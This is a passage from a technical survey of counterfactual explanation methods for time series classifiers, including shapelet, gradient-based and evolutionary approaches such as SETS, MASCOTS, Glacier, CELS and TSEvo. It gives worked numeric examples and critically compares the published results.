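A method that needs only the classifier's output can insert a shapelet and check the new prediction. *Motif-guided Time Series Counterfactual Explanations* (Li, Filali Boubrahimi and Hamdi, 2022) does this with a simple method, MG-CF, which keeps only the best subsequence of each class. Li et al. call these subsequences motifs, but they are effectively shapelets because MG-CF selects them by information gain. To save time, it considers only subsequences that are 30%, 50% or 70% of the length of the series. To turn a Gun series into a Point series,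 it pastes in the best Point subsequence at the time steps where that subsequence originally occurred.

The published algorithm then stops, whether or not the class has changed. It also inserts the same segment into every Gun query, overwriting at least 45 of the 150 steps on GunPoint, so the result reflects the Point class in general more than the query. On five two-class datasets, Li and colleagues found that MG-CF ran faster and changed fewer values than the averaging version of Native Guide, although they credit Native Guide with high validity.

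Bahri, Filali Boubrahimi and Hamdi (2022), in *Shapelet-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series*, use more shapelets and check the result of each edit. Their method, SETS, keeps only those shapelets that occur in a single class. It begins with the channel that has the highest-scoring shapelet and proceeds as follows:

1. Find the query's nearest neighbour in the target class.
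2. Remove the old class's shapelets from the query in order of information gain, overwriting each with the neighbour's values at the same time steps.
3. Insert the target class's shapelets, also in order of information gain. Each goes to the average position of its occurrences in the training data, rescaled to the range of the channel.
4. Stop as soon as the classifier predicts the target class.

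If this fails for each channel on its own, SETS combines the edits from several channels. The average position used in the third step can be a poor choice, because a shapelet that always occurs either early or late in the recording would be placed in the middle, where no training series has it.

Bahri and colleagues tested SETS on 1,354 12-hour recordings of solar magnetic activity, each labeled by the class of the strongest flare in the next 12 hours. They limited the search for shapelets to four hours. SETS changed 2.62 channels on average, and its counterfactuals had a mean L1 distance of 91 from the queries, compared with 2,132 for CoMTE's. In one case, inserting a single shapelet changed the prediction to X, the strongest class of flare. The researchers conclude that an extremely powerful flare will follow whenever this shapelet appears. That conclusion is too strong, because they mined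 the shapelet from fewer than a thousand recordings and whether it counts as present depends on a distance threshold.

A list of shapelets does not record their order. TeRCE, which the same group published in 2022, adds temporal rules, such as a dip in one channel coming before a peak in another. *Discord-based counterfactual explanations for time series classification* (Bahri, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes TeRCE as replacing the parts of the query that follow such rules with data from the nearest unlike neighbour. These rules could separate two classes that contain the same shapelets in a different order, where SETS would find no shapelets exclusive to either class.

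### DiscoX: removing what does not belong

Shapelet methods mine the training set in advance. DiscoX, which Bahri and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from the query and looks for the parts that are least like the target class. It joins all the training series of that class end to end, with gaps between them, and finds the best match in this long series for every window of the query. In the experiments, a window covers 10% of the query. The window whose best match is least similar to it is the main discord. DiscoX moves this window towards its match in steps of 1% and runs the classifier after each step. If the class hasn't changed when the replacement is complete, DiscoX adds the next discord.

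DiscoX can take the new values from any point in any training series of the target class, whereas Native Guide copies them from one neighbour at the same time steps. DiscoX standardises the windows before comparing them, so a match has a similar shape but may lie at a different height, and the copied values can create a jump where they meet the original series.

On GunPoint, with a residual network as the classifier, DiscoX changed 32% of the values and failed in 1% of attempts, while Native Guide changed 51% and failed in 51%. But Native Guide's failure rates are suspicious. They are close to 1/2 on the datasets with two classes, 2/3 on those with three and 6/7 on the one with seven, which is what would happen if the implementation worked for only one target class. On a dataset of meat spectra, the researchers did find that it succeeded only when the target was chicken.

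On four multivariate datasets, DiscoX failed in 7% to 14% of attempts with the residual network, but in 50% to 85% with MrSQM, a classifier based on symbolic patterns. DiscoX fails only after replacing every window of the query with one from the target class. A classifier may therefore not assign a series to the target class even when all of its pieces come from that class.

### MASCOTS: editing symbolic patterns

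With the methods above, the reader has to look at a plot to see what has changed. *MASCOTS* (Płudowski, Spinnato and colleagues, 2025) edits patterns that a reader can describe in words. It represents each series as a Bag-of-Receptive-Fields, a table of pattern counts. To build the table, a program slides a window along the series, standardises the values in the window, divides them into equal segments and averages each segment. It then labels each average as low, medium or high, with cut-offs at −0.43 and 0.43 standard deviations, which would make the three labels equally common in normally distributed data.

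The window 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 7, 7 has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.1. If it is divided into four segments, the standardised segment averages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the pattern is low, medium, medium, high.

MASCOTS uses the counts as follows:

1. Train a surrogate, here a small neural network, to predict the classifier's outputs from the pattern counts.
2. Use SHAP on the surrogate to find the pattern in the query that most supports the current class.
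3. Find the pattern that counts most against the current class. A penalty, λ, favours patterns similar to the one they would replace.
4. Go to a place where the supporting pattern occurs, choosing at random if there are several, and shift each segment up or down until the window shows the opposing pattern.
5. Run the original classifier. If the class is unchanged, recompute the counts and repeat, up to 20 times.

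MASCOTS would turn the example window into low, high, medium, high by raising the third and fourth values from 4 to about 6. Each segment moves as a block, so four numbers can describe the swap even if the window is long.

A swap in MASCOTS can change other patterns too, because the windows overlap and the shifted values also belong to other windows. Płudowski and colleagues' claim that a swap leaves all other patterns unchanged therefore cannot hold in general. This is another instance of the inversion problem. MASCOTS recounts after every swap, but this does not guarantee that the counts change as intended.

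The researchers tested MASCOTS on ten datasets with InceptionTime, a deep network, as the classifier. They compared it with the saliency-based M-CELS and with Glacier, which in this test searched the latent space of an autoencoder. The table shows the share of values each method changed, calculated from the researchers' figures for the share left unchanged.

| Method | Six univariate datasets | Four multivariate datasets |
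|---|---|---|
| MASCOTS, λ = 0.1 | 29% | 12% |
| MASCOTS, λ = 0 | 35% | 13% |
| M-CELS | 51% | 51% |
| Glacier | 100% | not tested |

MASCOTS needed about three swaps on average and took 23 minutes, compared with 26 minutes for Glacier and 55 for M-CELS. On the univariate datasets, MASCOTS and Glacier changed the class for about 41% to 44% of the queries, so most queries got no valid counterfactual. The multivariate results are hard to interpret because the classifier was poor. On Cricket, a set of umpires' hand signals, InceptionTime was right 24% of the time and the surrogate agreed with it 60% of the time, whereas both figures were 100% on GunPoint.

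MASCOTS can also explain classifiers that have no gradients. In one example, MultiRocket-Hydra, an ensemble without gradients, had labelled a heartbeat abnormal. MASCOTS replaced the pattern at steps 10 to 25 with high, high, medium, low, then the one at steps 30 to 37 with high, medium, low, low, and the label changed to normal. Here "high" means high for that window, not a high voltage. The first swap had little effect on the prediction, but it remains part of the explanation because the published MASCOTS algorithm, unlike CoMTE, does not remove unnecessary swaps.

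### ConceptCF: editing properties of the whole series

Some properties, such as the strength or rhythm of a movement, extend over the whole series and don't fit into a window. The Fourier transform captures rhythm by rewriting a series as a sum of waves with different frequencies, which add up to exactly the original series. *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (Kinjo, 2025) cites a method by Bahri and colleagues that builds counterfactuals from global features of this kind. However, changing a single wave alters practically every time step.

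Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptCF*, call such high-level properties concepts. They tried three ways of splitting a series into concepts: bands of Fourier frequencies, wavelets (short waves that also record when something happens) and a "human-centred" decomposition with six parts:

x = trend · t + bias + scale · (slow + variance · fast)

In this formula, t is time, bias is the mean and scale is the largest amplitude. The slow and fast parts are sequences of slow and fast fluctuations, and variance is a sequence that gives the strength of the fast fluctuations at each moment.

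Jutte and colleagues require each decomposition to be invertible, meaning that recombining the concepts of a series must reproduce it. Any edited list of concepts then produces some series, so the search can always continue. However, the new series may not have the concepts in the edited list. For instance, if ConceptCF replaces the slow fluctuations with those of another recording, the largest amplitude of the result may no longer equal the scale in the list.

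ConceptCF chooses the edits with a genetic algorithm, which starts from 50 copies of the nearest unlike neighbour and mutates all but one. A mutation can add noise to a number such as the scale, within the range found in the training data, swap a sequence for a similar one from a training series, or restore the query's own value. The algorithm scores candidates on the probability of the new class, the distance from the query, the share of concepts changed and an autoencoder's measure of plausibility, and subtracts a large penalty if the class is unchanged. The first generation includes the unaltered neighbour and the best two candidates always survive, so the final result can't score worse than the neighbour. As with Native Guide, the result is certain to be valid only if the classifier puts the neighbour in a different class from the query.

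In the paper's main example, a network classifies a phone's motion recording as walking. ConceptCF finds that the prediction would change to sitting if the scale were lower and the bias, which reflects the phone's orientation, were different. None of the five other methods compared produces an explanation that short.

The comparison with these methods covered five univariate datasets and a convolutional network. Four of the five implementations came from CFTS, Schlegel and Seidl's software library. Every method reached 100% validity, except the Wachter objective on one dataset. The table gives the averages for GunPoint. Sub-SpaCE uses a genetic algorithm to choose which subsequences to replace.

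| Method | Probability of new class | Distance from query | Share changed | Unit for share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptCF | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.33 | Concepts |
| Wachter objective | 0.88 | 0.04 | 1.00 | Time steps |
| Native Guide | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.35 | Subsequences |
| TSEvo | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.31 | Time steps |
| Glacier | 0.99 | 0.31 | 1.00 | Time steps |
| Sub-SpaCE | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.45 | Subsequences |

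Jutte and colleagues rank ConceptCF first for sparsity, but the last column shows that the methods' scores use different units. ConceptCF's 0.33 means that about two of six concepts changed. If one of them is the scale, nearly every time step has changed, and ConceptCF would also score close to 1 if measured in time steps, as the Wachter objective is. The 0.33 therefore supports the claim that ConceptCF's explanations are short, but not that its edits are small. On the motion data, its counterfactuals were clearly the closest to the query, at a distance of 0.19 against 0.54 for second-placed Native Guide. On the other four datasets, the Wachter counterfactuals were much closer.

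The three decompositions scored about equally well, so these measures are little help in choosing between "lower the scale" and "weaken the second frequency band". Jutte and colleagues say the choice depends on the user's needs and recommend a user evaluation, which they have not yet done.

### When the features do not fit the classifier

A short description of the change is easier to understand than a plot in which half the values have moved, but it is also easy to over-interpret. Running the classifier on the finished counterfactual confirms only that the whole edit flips the class, and the classifier may be responding to a property other than the one named in the explanation. For example, lowering the scale of a walking recording also makes every slope gentler and every peak lower. If the classifier reacts to steep slopes, "lower the scale" describes the edit correctly but is misleading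 about why the class changed.

The risk is greatest when the list of features leaves out what the classifier uses. Pattern counts do not record when a pattern occurs, so if a network told two classes apart by when the hand rises, the MASCOTS surrogate could not represent that difference. Standardising each window also removes its height, so the surrogate would have similar trouble with a classifier that depends on the level of the signal. Data preparation can remove a feature as well. The mean of a z-normalised series is always zero, so ConceptCF's bias carries no information.

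Shapelets have a related weakness. SETS and MG-CF mine them using the true labels of the training data, so they show how the classes differ, but the classifier may have learned something else, such as an artefact of the recording equipment. Inserting the shapelet may then have no effect. This failure suggests that the classifier doesn't use the expected signal, but a user who receives no explanation is unlikely to learn that. Using the true labels does mean that the slow search for shapelets doesn't have to be repeated for a new classifier on the same data, whereas MASCOTS has to train a new surrogate each time.

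A method may find no usable shapelet, either because a class consists of recordings in which nothing happens and so has no characteristic event to insert, or because a random search with a time limit overlooked the event that defines the class. SETS may then run out of channel combinations and return nothing, while MG-CF returns its edited series even if its class has not changed. ConceptCF can always fall back on the nearest unlike neighbour, but the explanation would then list nearly every concept as changed.

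## How can gradients be used to find the change?

A gradient-based method doesn't need a list of features because it uses the classifier to work out which way to change each value. The gradient of a loss contains one slope for each value in the series, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that value changed slightly. For a neural network, standard software computes all the slopes in one backward pass. The method moves every value a little in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the slopes and repeats.

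### One gradient step

The six-value example used for Native Guide also works for the Wachter objective. Its classifier adds the fourth value, three times the fifth and twice the sixth, and predicts Point when this score is below 6. Suppose the probability of Point, p, is 0.5 at a score of 6 and rises by 0.05 for every point the score falls. The query 0, 1, 5, 5, 2, 1 has a score of 13, so p is 0.15. With L1 as the distance, the loss is

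λ · (1 − p)² + Σ |x′ₜ − xₜ|

At λ = 10, lowering the fourth, fifth or sixth value reduces the first term at a rate of 0.85, 2.55 or 1.70 per unit, respectively. The first three values have no effect on it. One step of size 0.1 lowers the last three values from 5, 2 and 1 to 4.915, 1.745 and 0.83, and raises p to 0.21.

The L1 distance does not affect this first step. It has no single slope at the query, because it grows whether a value rises or falls, and software usually treats the slope there as zero. From the next step on, the distance pulls each changed value back towards its original value with a constant strength of 1. The classifier's push on the fourth value is now only 0.79, so that value returns towards 5. The push on every value weakens as p rises, so the sixth value eventually returns too. At the minimum, only the fifth value differs from the query.

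How far it moves depends on λ:

| λ | Fifth value at the minimum | Probability of Point | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.15 | Gun |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.33 | Gun |
| 10 | −1.44 | 0.67 | Point |

A search that raises λ from 1 to 5 to 10 therefore ends at the series 0, 1, 5, 5, −1.44, 1. This is further from the original than necessary, because the class flips when the fifth value drops below −0.33, at a λ of about 6.7. Raising λ in smaller increments would give a closer counterfactual but take more rounds of optimisation.

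### Why a distance penalty is not enough

The counterfactual in this example has a spike, dropping by 6.44 between the fourth and fifth steps and then climbing by 2.44. L1 causes this by concentrating the change where each unit of change affects the classifier's output most. L2 would spread the change out. The smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary lowers the last three values by 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which avoids the spike here, but on a real series L2 can make small edits almost everywhere.

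L1 searches can leave small edits everywhere as well. Nearly every value influences a real network's output, so the first step changes nearly all of them. The L1 distance then moves each value back by a fixed amount per step, which makes it slightly overshoot its original value. This probably explains why only two of the 150 changes were visible in the GunPoint counterfactual from Kan and colleagues. Those two form a zigzag on the falling edge of the curve, and no training recording contains anything similar.

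A heavier distance penalty would make the edits smaller but not more realistic, because neither term in the objective uses information about other real series. The distance term compares the candidate only with the query, and the other term depends only on the classifier's output, which can be high for a shape that never occurs. Later methods therefore add a term based on real series, restrict where the series may change, or do both.

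### TimeX: an average of the target class

*On the Mining of Time Series Data Counterfactual Explanations using Barycenters* (Filali Boubrahimi and Hamdi, 2022) proposed TimeX, which adds a loss term based on a DTW average of the target class. An ordinary average blurs events that happen at different times. If one series has a peak of 4 at the third step and another has it at the fifth, their average has two peaks of 2. A DTW average, or barycentre, aligns the series before averaging the matched points, so it keeps a single peak of 4. The loss term pulls the candidate towards this average, which favours a connected, realistic shape over isolated spikes.

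TimeX changes only the most significant segment, which rules out edits scattered over the whole series. But if two classes differ at both the start and the end of the recording, as in GunPoint, a single segment that covers both differences must also cover everything between them. An average also represents some classes badly. If half the series in a class have one peak and half have three, the average may resemble neither.

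SG-CF, another extension from 2022, uses a shapelet instead of an average. It adds a term to the Wachter loss for the distance between the candidate and a shapelet mined from the training set. The result depends on the quality of the shapelet, and the mining takes time.

### Glacier: protected time steps

Wang, Samsten and colleagues (2024) introduced Glacier in a paper of the same name. It lets the user discourage changes at chosen time steps. The loss, as the Python library tscf_eval implements it, is

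w · L_margin + (1 − w) · L_proximity

L_margin measures how far the probability of the target class is from the required level, which is 0.5 by default. L_proximity is the distance from the query, with the difference at each time step multiplied by a weight. Changes at a step are penalized if its weight is 1 and not penalized if it is 0. The number w sets the balance between the two terms. For a GunPoint series, a user could set the weights to 1 on the plateau and 0 at the start and end, so that the search mainly changes the movements to and from the holster.

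The protection is only a penalty, so a protected value can still change if the change raises the target probability enough. At unprotected steps, the loss doesn't stop values from moving far outside their normal range.

Glacier has several versions, which set the weights differently. The uniform version protects all steps equally, which makes it similar to the Wachter objective, and the unconstrained version protects none. According to *GALACTIC* (2026), a paper on counterfactuals for clustering, the global version uses one set of weights derived from the whole dataset. The example-specific version computes weights for each query with LIMESegment. LIMESegment cuts the series into segments, replaces random combinations of them with a background signal, and fits a linear model to estimate how much each segment contributes to the current class.

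The tscf_eval version allows changes to the quarter of segments that contribute least and protects the rest, whereas Native Guide overwrites the stretch that contributes most. Protecting the decisive part preserves the query's characteristic features, but the search may then have to make large changes elsewhere to flip the class. Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* that Glacier's results can be implausible if the saliency estimate picks out noisy or irrelevant regions.

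Glacier can also search in an autoencoder's latent space, as its predecessor LatentCF++ did. Gradients then pass back through both the classifier and the decoder. The decoder produces only shapes it has learned, which makes isolated spikes less likely. However, the decoder also reconstructs the whole series, so even protected time steps usually change a little. This is why Glacier changed 100% of the values in the MASCOTS experiments.

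Wang and colleagues tested Glacier on 40 UCR datasets and found that it did better than three competitors on proximity and on compactness, which measures how much of the series stays the same. Its validity was similar to that of the best competitor.

### CELS, M-CELS and Info-CELS: learning where to change

CELS, from 2023, uses gradients to decide how much of the nearest unlike neighbour to mix into the query at each time step. It learns a saliency map θ with one number between 0 and 1 per step, and builds the counterfactual as

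x′ = (1 − θ) · x + θ · neighbour

x′ keeps the query's value where θ is 0 and takes the neighbour's value where θ is 1. Every value of x′ lies between the query's and the neighbour's. The neighbour's fifth value is 0, so the spike of −1.44 in the earlier example could not occur.

*M-CELS* extends this to D channels and T time steps by giving every value in every channel its own θ. Its loss has three terms:

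λ · (1 − p) + (1/DT) Σ θ_d,t + (1/DT) Σ (θ_d,t − θ_d,t+1)²

Here p is the probability of the target class. The second term keeps the map small, which leaves most of the query unchanged. The third keeps the values of θ similar at neighbouring time steps, which favours connected edits. M-CELS starts from random values of θ and adjusts them for up to 1,000 rounds, with λ set to 1.

When the search ends, both methods apply a threshold to the map, which the M-CELS experiments set at 0.5. CELS sets every θ above the threshold to 1 and the rest to 0. M-CELS also sets the low values to 0 but keeps the high ones as they are. *Info-CELS* (Li, Bahri and colleagues, 2024) omits this step because it can undo the result of the search.

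The six-value example shows how. The neighbour's last three values are 4, 0 and −1. Suppose the search settles on a θ of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.45 for these steps:

| Method | θ after clean-up | Last three values | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CELS | 0, 1, 0 | 5, 0, 1 | 7 | Gun |
| M-CELS | 0, 0.9, 0 | 5, 0.2, 1 | 7.6 | Gun |
| Info-CELS | 0.2, 0.9, 0.45 | 4.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 5.6 | Point |

The search found a valid counterfactual, but the threshold removed two small changes it needed to be valid. Rounding also creates jumps wherever θ switches from 0 to 1.

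The experiments support this explanation. On seven UCR datasets, CELS flipped the predicted class for 50% to 82% of the queries, and Info-CELS flipped it for all of them. On GunPoint, the rates were 68% for CELS, 95% for an implementation of the Wachter objective, and 100% for Info-CELS. Outlier detectors flagged Info-CELS counterfactuals less often than CELS counterfactuals, or equally often, on every dataset. But Info-CELS changed more of the values in the time series than CELS did.

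Li and colleagues describe Info-CELS as providing 100% valid counterfactuals. They found this on seven datasets, but the loss does not guarantee it. At λ = 1, leaving the query unchanged gives a loss of at most 1, while replacing it completely with the neighbour gives a loss of at least 1. If a query flips only after an almost complete replacement, the solution with the lowest loss may therefore leave it in its original class. A larger λ makes this less likely. On the Coffee dataset, a λ of 0.3 was enough to flip every query, and higher values raised both the target probability and the distance.

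All three methods also depend on a single neighbour, and they mix its values with the query's at each time step without first aligning the two series. If the query peaks at the third step and the neighbour at the fifth, an equal mix of the two has two half-height peaks. TimeX's average avoids this problem.

### A soft-DTW term for plausibility

Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba (2026), in *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations*, change the series directly, as the Wachter objective does, but add a term that pulls it towards several real series of the target class. This term uses a form of DTW, so small shifts in timing cost little. The loss is

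L_prox + L_sparse + λ · (L_valid + L_DTW)

- L_prox is the squared L2 distance from the query, divided by the number of values.
- L_sparse is the L1 distance, also divided by the number of values.
- L_valid is max(0, τ − p), where τ is the required target probability. It is zero once p reaches τ, so the search gains nothing from pushing p higher.
- L_DTW is the average soft-DTW distance from the candidate to the query's k nearest neighbours in the target class.

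Ordinary DTW would be awkward in the last term because it does not have a slope everywhere. The best alignment, meaning the one with the smallest total squared difference, can switch suddenly as a value changes. For example, when the series 0, v, 2 is compared with 0, 2, the best alignment matches v with either the 0, for a total of v², or the 2, for a total of (v − 2)². The smaller total has a slope of about 2 just below v = 1, where v is matched with the 0, and about −2 just above it, where v is matched with the 2. At v = 1 the two alignments tie, and there is no single slope.

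Soft-DTW removes the kink by combining the costs a₁, a₂, … of all the alignments in a smooth approximation of the minimum:

−γ · log(e^(−a₁/γ) + e^(−a₂/γ) + …)

The slope of soft-DTW is a weighted average of the slopes of all the alignments, with the most weight on those with the smallest total distance. As v passes 1, the weight shifts gradually from one alignment to the other, so the slope passes smoothly through zero instead of jumping. The parameter γ controls the smoothing, and soft-DTW approaches ordinary DTW as γ approaches zero. Kostrzewa and colleagues use γ = 1, λ = 1 and k = 10.

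They compared their method with Glacier, in its uniform version, and M-CELS on eight datasets, using a small convolutional network as the classifier. One of the datasets, CBF, contains simulated curves of three shapes: cylinder, bell and funnel. The results on CBF were:

| Measure | Soft-DTW method | Glacier | M-CELS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1.000 | 0.360 | 0.226 |
| L1 distance | 9.871 | 4.062 | 1.500 |
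| L2 distance | 1.071 | 0.540 | 0.486 |
| DTW distance to target class | 0.194 | 1.415 | 2.402 |
| Share the isolation forest accepts | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.984 |

The soft-DTW method changed the predicted class for every query, while Glacier failed on almost two thirds of the queries and M-CELS on more than three quarters. Validity here means any change of class, so on CBF a counterfactual meant to be a bell would still be valid if the network labelled it a funnel. In the plotted example, the soft-DTW counterfactual takes on the shape of the target class, whereas the other two look more like adversarial examples.

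The tradeoff is that the soft-DTW method makes larger changes, with an L1 distance more than twice Glacier's. The real gap may be smaller, because the averages include failed attempts, and an edit that stops before the class flips tends to be small. The loss may also contribute to the gap, because as the formulas are written, L_prox and L_sparse are averages over all the values, while soft-DTW sums costs along the alignment and can easily outweigh them. The soft-DTW method often has larger distances in the other results too, but on Coffee its L1 distance was 5.979 and Glacier's was 9.182.

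The DTW row is weak evidence of plausibility because it reports the average DTW distance to the 10 nearest neighbours in the target class, which is almost the quantity that the method minimises. Kostrzewa and colleagues acknowledge that a good score is therefore expected, and stress the size of the improvement. They also state that their method has the best DTW score on every dataset, but M-CELS has a better score on Earthquakes (0.288 against 0.775). The isolation forest is a more independent check. Its results differ little between methods on CBF, but on Coffee it accepts all the soft-DTW counterfactuals and only 64% of those from M-CELS.

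The validity gap should also be interpreted cautiously. Kostrzewa and colleagues chose λ and k using CBF, GunPoint and one other dataset, all of which also appear in the results, but ran the competitors with their recommended settings. Glacier's validity on GunPoint was zero, yet Jutte and colleagues report 100% for it on the same dataset in their ConceptCF experiments, which used a different network and set-up. Glacier's validity must therefore be very sensitive to its settings, its implementation or the classifier. The comparison shows that the soft-DTW method works reliably with its default settings, but it does not show that Glacier generally fails.

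Pulling the candidate towards 10 neighbours works best when the target class has one typical shape. If the class has several, the neighbours may pull the candidate in different directions, and the result may not represent any of those shapes. In the tuning experiments, using more neighbours also made the counterfactuals less plausible.

### Gradient access, local optima and cost

All these methods need the classifier's gradients or an approximation of them. Wang and colleagues describe Glacier as model-agnostic, but a program with access only to the output probabilities has to estimate each slope by nudging one value and running the classifier again. A full gradient for one GunPoint series then takes at least 150 extra runs. To save time, tscf_eval estimates the slopes for only 50 randomly chosen values per step, which still takes at least 15,000 runs if the search uses all 300 steps. Estimation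 may also fail for tree-based classifiers, because their probabilities change in jumps, so most small nudges have no effect and the estimated slope is zero. tscf_eval warns users about this and recommends CoMTE or Native Guide instead.

Neural networks can have almost flat regions too. With a standard logistic output, the slope of the probability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at p = 0.0001. A search that starts from a very confident prediction may therefore barely move.

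The search can also stop at a local optimum, where every small change increases the loss although a better solution exists further away. Suppose the target class has a peak late in the recording and the query has the same peak early. Gradient steps only raise or lower the value at each time point, so they cannot move the peak to a later time and must shrink it while growing a new one. The classifier may give the two-peaked series in between a lower target probability than the query. Random restarts can help, but they may produce different explanations for the same query, as can the random initial map in CELS and its successors.

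Each new query also requires a new optimisation. Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues point out that computing time grows with the number of queries, and that nothing learned in one search speeds up the next. Soft-DTW makes each optimisation step slower because its computing time grows with the square of the series length. For the umpires' signals in Cricket, with 1,197 time steps, comparing the candidate with 10 neighbours means filling in about 14 million table cells at every optimisation step. Even the plain Wachter objective can be too slow. In tests by Kan and colleagues, it timed out on 6 of 13 multivariate datasets. On HandOutlines, whose series have 2,709 time steps, it timed out on every query with two of the three classifiers.

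## How can evolutionary search balance several aims at once?

Evolutionary methods keep a group of candidates, score each one on every aim separately, and return the best compromises they find. This means the decision about how much extra distance a higher target probability is worth can wait until after the search. Gradient methods require that decision in advance because they add the aims into a single loss. Evolutionary methods also need only the classifier's outputs, so they work with tree-based classifiers and others that have no gradients.

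### Weights or a Pareto front

Suppose a search has found three counterfactuals for a Gun series. The distances are relative to the nearest unlike neighbour, which is at 1.

| Candidate | Probability of Point | Relative distance | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.6 | 40% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.3 | 10% |
| C | 0.55 | 0.4 | 15% |

B is better than C on all three aims, so there is no reason to choose C. In general, one candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the higher probability and B is closer and sparser. The Pareto front consists of the candidates that no other candidate dominates, which here are A and B.

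Minimizing a weighted sum returns only one of them. Suppose the loss is w · (1 − p) + distance + share changed, where p is the probability of Point. At w = 1, the loss is 1.1 for A and 0.8 for B, so the search returns B. At w = 3, it is 1.3 for A and 1.6 for B, so the search returns A. The result changes at w = 2, but a user who set w to 1 and received B would not know that A existed.

Some compromises cannot be found with any choice of weights. A fourth candidate with a probability of 0.75, a distance of 0.5 and 30% of its values changed would also be on the front. Its probability equals the average of A's and B's, but its distance and share of values changed are worse than their averages, so either A or B has a lower loss whatever the weights. A search that keeps the whole front can still offer this candidate to a user who finds a probability of 0.60 too uncertain and changing 40% of the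 values too much.

### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm searches for the front by repeatedly recombining a population of candidates. Each round is called a generation. The six-value example used for Native Guide can illustrate one generation. The classifier's score is the fourth value plus three times the fifth plus twice the sixth, and the classifier predicts Point when the score is below 6. A candidate is a mask, a row of zeros and ones in which a one means "copy the neighbour's value at this step".

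1. Choose parents. Here they are 000110, which copies the fourth and fifth values, and 010001, which copies the second and sixth. Their scores are 6 and 9, so the classifier still labels both Gun.
2. Cross them over. Cutting both masks after the fifth position and exchanging the ends gives the children 000111 and 010000.
3. Mutate. Suppose a random change flips the fourth position of the first child, which becomes 000011.
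4. Select the candidates that go on to the next generation from the parents and children together.

With the probabilities from the gradient example, the four candidates compare as follows:

| Mask | Probability of Point | L1 distance | Share changed | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000110 | 0.50 | 3 | 33% | First |
| 010001 | 0.35 | 3 | 33% | Second |
| 000011 | 0.65 | 4 | 33% | First |
| 010000 | 0.15 | 1 | 17% | First |

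The last column shows how NSGA-II, the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm, ranks the candidates. It puts every candidate that no other dominates in the first front, removes these, puts the non-dominated candidates among the rest in the second front, and so on. It then fills the next generation front by front, starting with the first.

If the population has room for only two candidates, the first front is too large. NSGA-II then chooses among its candidates by crowding distance, which measures how far a candidate's scores are from those of its neighbours on the front. Candidates at the extremes of the front always rank first. Here these are 000011 and 010000, so the algorithm drops 000110.

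The mask 000011 is the counterfactual that Native Guide found. The other survivor, 010000, is useless as an explanation because it changes only a value that the classifier does not use. It survives because it is very close to the query. A Pareto front can therefore contain candidates that do not flip the class, unless the method penalises or excludes them.

### TSEvo: three kinds of mutation

Höllig, Kulbach and Thoma introduced TSEvo in 2022, and it is the evolutionary method that later papers most often use as a baseline. Its candidates are complete series, with one number for every value, and NSGA-II minimises three quantities. tscf-eval's *Source code for tscf_eval.counterfactuals.tsevo* defines them this way:

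- The output distance is 1 − p while the classifier still predicts the original class. Once the class has changed, it is 0.5 − p, or zero if p is above 0.5.
- The input distance is the average absolute difference from the query.
- The third is the share of values changed.

The search starts from about 50 identical copies of the query, so all variety has to come from mutation. There are three kinds, all of which draw on the training series that the classifier assigns to the target class:

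- A window mutation picks one of these series at random and copies 5, 10 or 20 consecutive values from it at the same time steps.
- A frequency mutation also picks one at random, splits it and the candidate into waves with the Fourier transform, and replaces one band of the candidate's frequencies.
- A noise mutation redraws about a tenth of the values at random, using the mean and spread of all these series at each step.

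The window mutation is the default and the only mutation that keeps real segments intact. The frequency mutation can change a rhythm, which the window mutation cannot easily do, but its changes, like any edit to a wave, are not sparse. Crossover swaps whole windows between two candidates, so most of the copied segments stay intact.

The unchanged query has an input distance of zero and no changed values, so nothing can dominate it and it stays on the front. The code therefore has to pick a valid candidate at the end. It picks the one closest to the query and uses the target probability only to break ties. The output distance is already zero at a probability of 0.5, so a higher probability doesn't improve a candidate's score during the search either. This may be why TSEvo's counterfactuals averaged a target probability of only 0.50 on GunPoint in tests by Jutte and colleagues, although they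 used another implementation. With more than two classes, tscf-eval's version accepts any class except the original one.

None of TSEvo's three aims concerns where the changes are, so ten changed values in one window score the same as ten scattered ones. In *TX-Gen*, Huang, Kitharidis and colleagues (2024) found that TSEvo's counterfactuals had 13.8 separate changed stretches on average, compared with 1.8 for Native Guide's, and a reader would have trouble interpreting so many scattered changes.

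### Sub-SpaCE and Multi-SpaCE: searching over masks

Sub-SpaCE makes the number of changed stretches one of the aims. It evolves masks like those in the six-value example and copies all new values from the nearest unlike neighbour, so the search determines only which positions to change. This greatly reduces the choices, but 150 time steps still allow 2¹⁵⁰ masks, about 10⁴⁵, so Sub-SpaCE uses a saliency map to choose its starting masks. Its mutations are designed to keep the changes in a few stretches, because flipping positions at random would mostly create isolated one-step edits.

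Sub-SpaCE combines its aims in a weighted sum and handles only one channel. *Multi-SpaCE* (Refoyo and Luengo, 2025) instead uses NSGA-II to balance proximity, sparsity, plausibility and contiguity, and it can edit different subsequences in different channels. Contiguity means that the changed values form few separate stretches. For example, the masks 000011 and 010001 both change two values, but the first is more contiguous because its changes form one stretch instead of two.

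Contiguity and sparsity can conflict. If two edited windows are three steps apart, copying the values between them leaves one stretch instead of two, with fewer joins between copied and original values, but changes up to three more values. This might join two fragments of the same hand movement in a GunPoint series, but overwrite a normal wave between two abnormal ones in a heartbeat. The better choice depends on what the segments represent, so it makes sense to keep both candidates on the front.

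Refoyo and Luengo report perfect validity for Multi-SpaCE. As with Native Guide, this comes mainly from the copying, since a mask of all ones turns the query into the neighbour. The evolutionary search makes the edit smaller or more compact.

In Schlegel and Seidl's experiments, evolutionary methods changed as little as 10% of a series, while unconstrained optimisation could change more than 70%, though by very small amounts.

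### TX-Gen: three numbers per candidate

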